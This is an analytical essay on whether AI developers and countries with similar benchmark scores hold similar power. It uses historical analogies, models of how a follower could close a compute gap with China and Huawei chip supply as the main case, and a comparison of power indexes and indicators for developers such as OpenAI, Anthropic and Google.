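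The US Navy kept its pilots and created a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921. A later law required carrier captains to be aviators, so an ambitious officer could fly without ruining his career. Officers at the Naval War College war-gamed carrier battles and found that striking power depended on how many aircraft a fleet could get into the air at once. Joseph Reeves, who had run the college's tactics department, took command of the experimental carrier Langley in 1925 and worked out how to launch and land more planes. Even so, van Tol dates the mature use of American carriers as an independent strike force to 1944.

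Tsukamoto also presents the historian Geoffrey Till's explanation, which puts more weight on strategy. Britain had to prepare for Germany and Italy as well as Japan, and it feared air raids on its own cities, so it had less money for carriers. It was also stuck with its early ships and their older designs, while a 1922 naval treaty let the United States and Japan convert large, unfinished warships into carriers.

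Three navies are too few to separate these explanations. The United States and Japan both kept naval aviation inside the navy, which fits van Tol's account, but both also expected to fight across the Pacific, which fits Till's. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since old ships gave British officers few chances to discover what better ships could do.

Britain kept its ability to invent. *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, by Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, describes how the Royal Navy later developed the angled deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid before the US Navy did. These inventions made it practical to fly fast jets from carriers, and the US Navy adopted all three for its much larger fleet.

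### How the United States overtook more inventive countries

Ding's best historical parallel for AI is the second industrial revolution, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Germany led in chemistry and had excellent scientific education, but the United States became the most productive large economy. Ding's explanation, discussed in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is that American companies used machine tools and interchangeable parts much more widely.

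Machine tools helped more kinds of business than a breakthrough in dye chemistry did. Before interchangeable parts, a skilled worker had to file each piece of a gun or sewing machine until it fitted. Machine tools that cut every piece to the same size removed most of that work, and manufacturers could then use similar tools to make bicycles and, later, cars. Each new use created demand for engineers who understood the tools, and those engineers could take their knowledge to other industries.

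Other historians give more weight to America's natural advantages. The economic historian Gavin Wright argued in 1990 that American manufacturing depended heavily on the country's abundant minerals. A large domestic market also made it worthwhile to buy expensive machinery. These explanations are compatible with Ding's, but they make it harder to tell how much of America's success came from training engineers.

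In a podcast transcript from ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, Ding says his book tries to explain how technology produced Britain's economic leadership, if technology was the main cause, but not everything about Britain's earlier rise to great-power status. Productivity is also only one part of power. Wei and Solingen point out that countries that spread technology well don't always come to dominate others.

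### Why a small nuclear arsenal can be enough

Nuclear weapons are the strongest argument against treating quantity as power. When China tested its first one in 1964, the United States had roughly 30,000. A small arsenal can still deter a much larger one if its owner can probably hit back after being attacked. Suppose each of N warheads has a chance s of surviving a first strike and a chance d of then reaching its target. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

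1 − (1 − s × d)^N

If only a tenth of the warheads survive and half of those reach their targets, s × d is 0.05. With 10 warheads, the probability that at least one reaches its target is 40 percent. With 50 it is 92 percent, and with 500 it is almost 100 percent. The first few dozen warheads therefore matter far more than the next several hundred. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one attack could destroy every warhead at the same base. A country therefore also has to hide or disperse them.

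Horowitz's theory helps explain why poor countries can sometimes follow rich ones in acquiring nuclear weapons. These weapons are expensive, but they require much less reorganization than a carrier fleet, which needs thousands of people to work together every day.

Scholars disagree about whether extra warheads are useful. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that countries with larger arsenals more often got their way in nuclear crises, but Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have found that nuclear weapons do little to help a country force concessions from others. A small arsenal is most useful for preventing an invasion, and it doesn't help a country win customers or run a productive economy.

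Even that limited kind of power matters for multipolarity, because a country doesn't need to match a stronger rival in everything to avoid being dominated by it. If AI offered a similar deterrent, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could remain independent, and near-equal scores would be better evidence of a balance of power than the tank and carrier cases suggest.

### Which uses of AI resemble warheads and which resemble tanks

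AI resembles nuclear weapons where one success is enough, and tanks where the result depends on numbers, connections and training.

| Use of AI | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a severe flaw in an important computer system | Warheads | One flaw may be enough, and a weaker model may never find it |
| Helping to design a chemical or biological weapon | Warheads | A few correct answers could do great harm |
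| Analyzing images from satellites and drones | Tanks | More copies can cover more places, but analysts must be able to use the results |
| Writing software or answering customers | Tanks | Each piece of work adds a little value |
| AI research | Both | One idea can matter a great deal, but testing ideas takes many chips |

A software flaw is a much worse deterrent than a warhead, though. Its owner can't prove that it works without helping the other side find and fix it, and the other side may also fix it by accident in a routine update. A leader with ten times as many copies of an equally good model could search its own systems more thoroughly and remove most of the flaws before a follower used them. In cybersecurity, having more copies can therefore weaken a threat that depends on reaching a threshold.

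Biological weapons are harder to defend against, but someone still has to make them, and a government that used one might infect its own population. No current use of AI clearly gives a follower the kind of protection that a nuclear arsenal does. Most uses that bring in revenue or help an armed force every day are more like tanks than nuclear weapons.

### How analysts apply the theories to AI

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. In his 2025 reply to critics, he argues that American policymakers worry too much about keeping inventions from leaking to China. He would rather they train more engineers and keep admitting Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI talent.

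Other writers use much the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can work on frontier models and deploy AI widely at the same time, and that this may matter more to the rest of Asia than who has the smartest model. Current adoption figures don't settle the disagreement, because Americans use AI more but Chinese companies report adopting it more.

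David Kang, one of the reviewers in the 2025 discussion, adds that China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that efficiency matters as well as size. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had about 71 percent of America's GDP and 85 percent of its GDP per person, but didn't overtake the United States. China's GDP is now about 65 percent of America's, with much lower output per person. But Japan's economy stopped catching up for many reasons, so its failure is weak evidence about China's prospects.

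Daniel Drezner's criticism is a more serious problem for forecasting. He argues that Ding can identify general-purpose technologies only after they have spread, and that their benefits may take decades to appear. Ding answers that researchers can measure early signs, such as how many kinds of patent mention a technology. Such measures might show that AI is a general-purpose technology, but not which country will use it best.

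Horowitz applied his ideas to AI in 2018, comparing it to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a single weapon. Recent work on the American military supports his emphasis on organization. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) uses the case of autonomous drones to examine eight bottlenecks. They include organizational and operational problems as well as technical ones, according to a GovAI summary. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, expects AI to spread less easily in drones and other physical systems than it has in intelligence analysis.

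### What the past can't show

A writer can make technical parity look unimportant by choosing only cases where rivals with equal technology ended up unequal. *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* has a table of innovators that lost to imitators, including EMI and the maker of the first diet cola. Suppose rivals with equal technology competed 100 times and ended up about equal in 90 of those contests. A writer could still fill a chapter with the other ten. They could write the same chapter if all 100 contests had ended unequally, so readers can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

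The theories rest on more than such lists. Teece also describes inventors, such as Universal Oil Products, that did well without owning complementary assets. Universal Oil Products developed and licensed refining processes. Ding includes Japan, which led in consumer electronics without overtaking the United States, and he tests his theory statistically on a wider group of countries. Still, researchers have only three industrial revolutions to study, with few great powers in each.

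Most of the cases also began with one side technically ahead. EMI and the Royal Navy had clear leads, and Germany was ahead of the United States in chemistry. The cases are good evidence that a technical lead doesn't guarantee power, and therefore that equal technology doesn't guarantee equal power. But they can't show how much power will differ between two technically equal AI developers.

AI also differs from earlier technologies in how quickly its skills spread. A navy had to train each pilot individually, but a developer can copy what a model has learned onto all its chips. Rivals may be able to copy some of it too. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can learn from publicly released models without breaking into military systems. They would still have to connect the AI to their own systems and train their own staff, as the Pentagon's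 slow replacement of Claude suggests.

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it can replace workers and help spread itself. If agents could connect themselves to a company's systems and redesign its work, a country would need fewer of the engineers who are central to Ding's theory. It would need more chips instead, which would favor the United States. Even then, companies would have to decide what to let the agents do.

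Faster diffusion would also make a lead in model quality more important. If a technology takes 40 years to spread through an economy, a follower that gets it seven months late misses 1.5 percent of that time. If the technology spreads in two years, the same delay is 29 percent. Having the best model first may therefore matter more than the historical cases suggest, especially for an armed force or company that has already done most of the integration.

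## How fast a follower could turn latent power into working capacity

A follower that can run only a tenth as many copies as the leader may not stay that far behind for long. It can reassign chips from research to serving customers within days or weeks, and rent more within months. Building data centers takes about a year, and building chip factories takes many years. China's main problem is the factories, because it has plenty of electricity and engineers but can't make enough advanced chips. Whether any follower catches up in time also depends on how soon the leader can use its advantage.

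### Latent and mobilized power

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguishes a state's latent power, meaning its wealth and population, from the armed forces it has already built. A rich country with a small army is weak today but could be strong in a few years. An AI developer's latent power includes spare electricity, as well as engineers and chips now used for other work. Copies of a model already doing the intended work are mobilized power, the equivalent of existing armed forces.

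Nuclear latency is a narrower version of the same idea. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has tonnes of separated plutonium and the skills to build a bomb. For such a country, the time it would need to build one after deciding to do so matters most, compared with the time others would need to respond. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Iran to need at least a year, rather than two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb.

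American aircraft production in the Second World War shows how fast a country can mobilize under good conditions.

| Year | Military aircraft built (approximate) | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 3.2 times |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 2.5 times |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8 times |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1 times |

Output grew 16-fold in four years, doubling every year on average. British and French orders had paid for some of the expansion before 1941. The American government then financed new plants, car companies converted to war work, and millions of unemployed people were available to hire. No enemy could bomb the factories. Even so, Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and didn't reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

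The United States also replaced an input it had lost. Japan's conquests cut off most of the American supply of natural rubber in early 1942, and US production of synthetic rubber rose from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to over 700,000 in 1944. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber. China lacks the most advanced chipmaking machinery, which is much harder to reproduce.

### Four ways to get more capacity

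The fastest option is to run the finished model on chips that researchers were using. This takes hours to weeks, because the chips, power and network are already in place. OpenAI did it in March 2025, when its new image generator attracted more users than it could serve. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had sacrificed future work by taking the chips from research. A developer that uses half its compute for research can at most double the number of copies it runs this way, and it stops improving its model in the meantime. If the leader does the same, the ratio between their numbers of copies doesn't change.

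Renting chips takes months. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes how ByteDance used a Singaporean subsidiary to rent chips in Norway from the British cloud company Nscale. The subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports newer deals with ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies, including Tencent's plan to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. The Norwegian and Indonesian chips together equal roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic got far more computing capacity by leasing SpaceX's Colossus 1.

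A government can close off chip rentals abroad about as quickly as a company can use them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rent chips abroad. The rule requiring licenses took effect in November, and Nscale's new deals now face review under it.

A new data center usually takes a year or more to build. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the pace in China at 100 megawatts in 12 months. That would power about 95,000 H100-equivalents with the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI had in 2025. In 2024, xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in only about four months, but it started with an empty factory building.

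Chip factories take the longest to bring into production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and did not begin mass production there until late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips and could buy every machine it needed.

### How long it takes to close a tenfold gap

If a follower's capacity grows by the same factor every year, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level is

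years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth)

With a tenfold gap and growth of 3.4 times a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the world's capacity to serve a model of a given size, the answer is ln(10) / ln(3.4) ≈ 1.9 years. By then the leader will normally have grown as well. The time until the two are equal is

years = ln(ratio) / ln(follower's growth / leader's growth)

If both grow at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the follower never catches up.

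| Gap | Follower's yearly growth | Leader's yearly growth | Time to leader's present level | Time to equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.4 times | 3.4 times | 1.9 years | Never |
| 10 times | 3.4 times | 2 times | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.4 times | 3.3 years | Never (gap reaches 29 times in two years) |
| 6 times | 3.4 times | 2 times | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 2 times | 4 months | 9 months |

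The time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level matters when a task requires a fixed number of copies. A navy that needs a certain number of copies to check all its satellite images can do so once it has them, whether or not its rival's capacity has grown. The time the follower needs to draw equal with the leader matters when the two sides work against each other, as attackers and defenders of computer networks do.

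### Why China can't simply make more chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and estimates of how many it made in 2025 differ fourfold. The American government expected 200,000, while *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) cites an estimate of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites the same firm for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, although the firm thought Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips. That would be enough for 750,000 of Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. The gap probably comes mostly from different assumptions about whether Huawei could get enough high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024.

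Making the silicon is also difficult. A lithography machine uses light to project circuit patterns onto it, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it can't export them to China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that works with Huawei, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that fewer than 50 percent of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's at the same level of technology. SMIC therefore has to process at least 1.8 times as much silicon for each working chip.

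Huawei's software is less stable than Nvidia's, but this hurts training more than deployment. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. If China mobilized to run more copies of its models, it could therefore use chips that developers would rather not train on.

Huawei's next chips are also due sooner than McGuire expected in December 2025. Huawei then planned to release the Ascend 960, its first chip to outperform Nvidia's H200, in late 2027. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that one version will now come in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand, and an earlier launch doesn't solve that.

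### Imports, smuggling and spare electricity

China could add chips faster by buying them. American rules from January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that this would allow 890,000 chips, more than double Chinese manufacturers' expected output for the year. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips would have increased the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by more than three-quarters. But none had arrived by April, the former official David Feith told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). The American licensing terms were strict, and Chinese customs officials had at first blocked the chips, perhaps to make companies buy from Huawei.

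Some chips reach China illegally. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be 1.0 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of models, so that median may be too low. Feith also describes an apparent gap in the rules that let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips until the Commerce Department issued guidance on May 31, 2026.

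If China could get the chips, it could probably power them. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and expect 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. That ratio of 2.3 to 1 is much smaller than the gap in AI chips. It is rough, because many of these data centers hold ordinary servers and published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, but it suggests that chips are scarcer than power in China.

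### Will the gap widen or narrow?

The best argument for a wider gap compares what each side is adding with what it already has. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, which expected American production of 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and at most 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of 43 to 1. Suppose the United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with 1, and American capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year, to 34 units. If China adds only Huawei's chips, it gains

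24 / 43 ≈ 0.56 units

and the gap grows from 10 to 1 to about 22 to 1. Huawei would have to make roughly four times the high estimate to prevent this. Alternatively, China could get another 1.8 units from abroad, which on the same production figures would be about 1.3 million H200s. The January rules might have allowed that many, since Phillips-Robins and Tan thought they could permit as many as 2 million. Access to foreign chips therefore decides in the short run whether the gap widens.

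McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind even if it makes 4 million chips in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and their number is also growing. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* is even more pessimistic, estimating that a year's output of 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips would amount to less than 1 percent of its American competitors' computing capacity. There is also a large gap in planned spending. Four large American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, while Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year.

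McGuire and Feith both want stricter export controls, and McGuire's comparison omits China's other chip designers. But the gap in production is so large that moderate errors would not reverse their conclusion.

The best argument for a narrower gap is that China's capacity could grow very quickly in the 2030s if it learned to make advanced lithography machines, since it already has most of what a huge AI industry needs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts large numbers of domestically made Chinese chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement remains mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that Huawei hoped to use EUV lithography in volume production by 2027. It also notes that China came to lead in electric cars without having mastered petrol engines, so China might find another route to advanced chips.

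Export controls may even have encouraged this, according to a report described in Hale (2026), *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. Feith disagrees, because China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without comparable controls. China would probably have pursued its own chips anyway, but its companies had much less reason to buy Chinese chips while they could get Nvidia's.

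Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* argues that the rate of progress matters as much as the size of a lead. But faster progress can still take a long time to close a gap. Blablová and Rahman found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips grew about 24 percent a year, compared with 13 percent for other chips, and suggested that parity could come with the next generation. Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the Ascend 910C, so at those rates parity would take

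ln(2.5) / ln(1.24 / 1.13) ≈ 10 years

| Source | Period | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 2025 to 2027 | Huawei's output falls from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, even with high production |
| Rhodium Group | 2027 | The United States has 7 to 12 times Chinese firms' capacity, depending on enforcement |
| Blablová and Rahman | To 2030 | China remains at a substantial disadvantage |
| AI Futures Project | 2030s | China makes significant numbers of its own chips, early or late in the decade |

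These forecasts don't conflict much. The gap seems likely to widen for the next few years unless China gets many more foreign chips, and it could narrow in the 2030s.

### Putting a country's chips into one project

A country can match a single foreign developer even if its total capacity is smaller than the other country's. In its scenario, AI Futures Project gives the United States 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent. Several companies divide the American chips, so the largest project has only 15 to 20 percent of the world's total. If China put 10 percent of the world's chips into a single project, the largest American project would have 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese one, although the United States would have five times as many as China overall.

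A gap that small might not slow research much. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so the American project would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

China had not pooled its chips to that extent by late 2026, when dozens of developers were still competing. It launched a national computing network in 2022, which CSIS compares to an electricity grid. The network's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops (300 × 10^18 operations a second). CSIS counts each H100 as 4 petaflops, so the target equals only 75,000 H100s, fewer than in xAI's first Memphis cluster. CSIS suggests that China may have chosen a modest target to avoid provoking a stronger American response.

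Pooling chips is easier for running a model than for training one, because separate requests can go to different data centers. Chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, which is harder over long distances and between Huawei and Nvidia chips. Even so, CSIS thinks China could assemble clusters as large as the biggest American ones for some years, until training requires millions of chips around 2030.

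Pooling chips could help one Chinese developer match the leader's model, but it wouldn't increase China's total supply, so the country would still run far fewer copies than the United States. Other Chinese companies would lose the chips they use to serve customers, and less competition might slow progress. The American government could respond by pooling American companies' chips, which would restore the original gap.

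### How much of Google's reserve is really available

Google has the same kind of reserve inside one company. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used less than half of the chips Google was running. If Google gave DeepMind all of them, it would have almost twice OpenAI's capacity. If Google also gave it the chips it owned but had not yet switched on, DeepMind would have almost three times OpenAI's capacity. Google could move chips from its own services within weeks, but it would have to wait for cloud contracts to end and new data centers to open before it could move the rest.

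Google's reserve of chips is a good reason to expect it to pull ahead in a long contest. It designs its own chips and can pay for them from advertising. But most of the reserve is already in use. Search and advertising pay for Google's AI, so taking their chips would be expensive, and cloud customers such as Anthropic have contracts for theirs. Google also agreed to rent chips from SpaceX, so it probably doesn't have many to spare.

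OpenAI is also growing quickly. If its capacity tripled every year, in about a year it would have the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025, though Google would have more by then. Meta has a smaller reserve. It could roughly double its laboratory's capacity by reassigning the chips it uses to select posts and advertisements, but advertising revenue funds the laboratory.

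### Months or years

If a leader could secure a lasting advantage within six months, a follower would have to respond with the chips it already had and whatever it could rent. That might double the number of model copies it could run, but it wouldn't close a tenfold gap. Months could matter mainly because AI may speed up AI research, so the leader could soon have a much better model as well as more copies.

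A follower has more time in most other uses of AI. The Pentagon took seven months just to replace Claude, and companies can take years to reorganize their work. In two years, a follower that can buy as many chips as it wants could reach the leader's present capacity. China can't count on that while the United States restricts its chip purchases and rentals. Over ten years or more, China's own chip factories and abundant electricity could matter more than today's gap.

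France had ordered thousands of American aircraft, but most had not arrived when it surrendered in June 1940. Britain took over the contracts and held out long enough to use the planes.

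## Indicators of power beyond benchmarks

No AI developer leads on every indicator of power. OpenAI has the most consumer users and perhaps the most computing capacity, Anthropic sells the most model access to companies, and Google has much more money than either. An overall ranking depends on how these indicators are combined. Political scientists have long faced the same problem in comparing countries.

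### How scholars measure the power of countries

The usual way to measure a country's power is to add up its resources. The Composite Index of National Capability averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel output, military spending and military personnel. By this measure, China has been the world's most powerful country since 1996. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such indexes overrate poor, populous countries because they don't subtract the resources those countries need to feed, police and protect their people. A country can use only what is left over to influence others.

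Beckley wants to subtract these costs from a country's resources, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his later book, explains. Historical data on the costs are scarce, so he uses a proxy:

power ≈ GDP × GDP per head

The economist Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was 1.9 times the size of Britain's, but that British output per head was six times as high as China's. The proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, makes Britain about 3.2 times as powerful, which fits its victories in the two Opium Wars better than GDP alone does. Beckley found that the proxy also did better at predicting who won wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years.

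It can give strange results, though. China now has about 65 percent of America's GDP and four times its population, so its power relative to America's would be

0.65 × (0.65 / 4) ≈ 0.11

The formula implies that China is one-ninth as powerful as the United States, which few military planners would accept. It also implies that a country would double its power by losing half its people, if its output stayed the same. The idea of subtracting costs is better than this shortcut for doing it.

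AI developers use some of their chips to serve free users, which leaves fewer for paid work and research. If a developer has 2 million chips and free users take up 500,000 of them, it has 1.5 million left. But free users also give it influence and data, so whether to subtract those chips depends on the kind of power one wants to measure.

### Why adding and multiplying give different winners

Suppose two developers have these scores out of 100:

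| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | 90 | 60 |
| Number of copies | 90 | 60 |
| Access to customers and governments | 15 | 60 |
| Average | 65 | 60 |
| Product | 121,500 | 216,000 |

Averaging the three scores puts Developer A ahead, but multiplying them gives Developer B a result 1.8 times Developer A's. Multiplying is closer to the truth because it treats all three factors as necessary, whereas averaging lets more copies make up for poor access.

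Multiplication can go too far. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes multiplying scores for different abilities of an AI system, so that a zero on any of them makes the total zero. If one did this with types of access, Anthropic would have no power at all, because the Pentagon has excluded it. The earlier formula of quality × copies × access avoids this if one adds up the different kinds of access:

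power ≈ quality × copies × (consumer access + business access + government access)

### What existing AI indexes measure

The best-known AI index for countries is Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which adds each country's weighted scores on a set of indicators. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) scored 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups. On each indicator, the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Four senior members of the team proposed weights, and the tool uses the median of their proposals. The United States scored 70 for 2023, China 40 and the United Kingdom 27.

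Research and development counts for 29 percent of the total, the economy for 23 percent and infrastructure for 17 percent. Multiplying each group's weight by the weights within it produces some odd priorities. Having a national AI strategy counts for more of the total score (4.4 percent) than producing notable AI models (3.7 percent), and no indicator measures how good the models are.

Some of these weights reflect missing data. Fattorini and colleagues lowered the weight of infrastructure because they had no figures on data centers, and left out business use of AI because surveys covered too few countries. Infrastructure and business use are both central to power. But the tool measures how active a country is in AI, and users can change the weights.

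The scaling also makes each country's score depend on the others. American private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in 2023 and China's was $7.8 billion. If the lowest country had almost none, China would get about 12 points out of 100. If American investment then doubled, China's score would fall to about 6 even if its own investment stayed the same. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) avoids this by using fixed high and low reference values, although someone still has to choose them.

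Changes in method make it hard to compare a country's scores over time. AI Spectrum India reports that the 2025 edition of Stanford's tool cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* gives newer scores of 78.6 for the United States and 36.95 for China. The gap grew from 30 points to almost 42, but the new method may account for some of that growth.

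How an index weights its components can matter even more. In Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece that ranks 24 economies, the United States comes third if AI and computing count heavily, and tenth if all six components count equally. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* defines power as a country's ability to achieve its interests, but it scores resources such as investment and skilled people. By default, semiconductors count for 35 percent of its total and AI for 25 percent.

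Companies are harder to score than countries. Countries have statistical offices and fairly clear borders, whereas developers keep much of their data secret and often have unclear boundaries. Google DeepMind could borrow chips from the rest of Google, for instance, and Microsoft runs copies of OpenAI's models that OpenAI doesn't control. There is also no way yet to check how much weight each indicator should get, because AI developers have had few contests with a clear winner, whereas Beckley could test his formula on two centuries of wars.

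### Seven indicators for developers

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Congress's auditor, GAO, advises analysts to decide which outcome they care about before choosing indicators. It also separates drivers, which help cause an outcome, from signals, which show progress toward it. Chips and cash are drivers of a developer's power, while revenue and users are mostly signals. Adding all four counts some power twice, because developers use chips to earn revenue.

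| Indicator | Who publishes it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Epoch AI (estimates of total compute), OpenAI (total power) | Weeks by reassigning chips, a year or more by building |
| Tokens served | Google (occasional totals), OpenRouter (its own traffic) | Days |
| Revenue | Listed companies, press reports on private ones | Months |
| Consumer users | Developers, Sensor Tower, Similarweb | Months |
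| Business share | Ramp (monthly), Menlo Ventures (yearly) | Months |
| Government access | Officials, courts, contract records | A day to lose on paper, many months to gain |
| Cash and credit | Listed companies, lenders, press reports | Years for cash, days for credit |

**Inference compute** is the best guide to how many copies a developer can run, but estimates are often too uncertain to show who has more. Epoch AI's median estimates of total compute put OpenAI 10 percent ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is only about a 60 percent chance that OpenAI was ahead. The estimates also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. Lawmakers more often use training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that training compute is a poor guide to risk because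 it ignores how companies distribute and adopt the model.

**Tokens served** are a closer measure of what the copies do. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. That is more than twice Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI in the same month. But Epoch estimated only the tokens that OpenAI's models generated, while Google's total presumably includes text its models read, so Google's models may not have done more work than OpenAI's.

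**Revenue** shows that customers value the work enough to pay for it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls it a "singularly important" metric, because developers can keep increasing their compute only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. Revenue can still understate growth in use. If a developer halves its price and usage then rises by 80 percent, its revenue falls by 10 percent.

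Developers also differ in how they count sales through cloud companies. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) therefore relies on the share of revenue from each type of customer, which it considers more stable than total revenue. It estimates that business customers provide about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 34 percent of OpenAI's. By the third quarter of 2026, however, OpenAI reportedly got more than half of its revenue from businesses. Either the earlier estimate was wrong or these shares can change within months.

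The number of **consumer users** indicates how many people a developer could influence or sell to, but not how much they use its assistant. Hours of use or number of prompts would measure that better.

**Business share**, a share of current customers, shows which models companies have built into their work but not how hard it would be for those companies to leave. *The Inference Bottleneck* reports that Microsoft's share of paid AI users fell from 18.8 to 11.5 percent, even though many companies already use its office software.

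**Government access** is the hardest to measure. Contract values are a poor guide, since the four developers with equal Pentagon contracts ended up with very different roles. The number of analysts who use a model on classified networks and the time it saves them would be more useful measures, but governments rarely publish them.

**Cash and credit** determine how long a developer can keep buying compute. Beckley's point about costs applies here because much of the money may already be promised to suppliers. A developer with $40 billion in cash that spends $15 billion and takes in $10 billion a quarter can last eight quarters. If its quarterly revenue drops to $8 billion, it can last fewer than six. Credit can disappear much faster because lenders can change their minds in a week.

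### Does the same developer lead everywhere?

The table below gives rough standings for autumn 2026, except that the compute ranks are for December 2025.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | SpaceXAI | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Joint 1st | Joint 1st | 3rd | Behind | Behind | 4 to 9 months behind |
| Total compute | 1st, narrowly | 3rd | 2nd | 4th | 5th | Far behind |
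| Tokens served | High | Unknown | Probably 1st | Unknown | Unknown | High on OpenRouter |
| AI revenue | Top two | Top two | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Low |
| Consumer users | 1st | Probably 4th | 2nd | Probably 3rd | Unclear | Large in China |
| Business share | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | Unclear | Small, growing | High use, low spending |
| Military access | Strong | Excluded | Strong | Unclear | Growing | Unclear, in China |
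| Cash and credit | Needs investors | Needs investors | 1st | Strong | Strong, through SpaceX | Uneven |

OpenAI comes closest to leading on every indicator, but it depends on investors and rents its chips. Google is strongest in reserves, such as money and chips it could reassign. The ranks don't show the size of the gaps, since second place in compute is close to first, while Chinese developers are far behind both.

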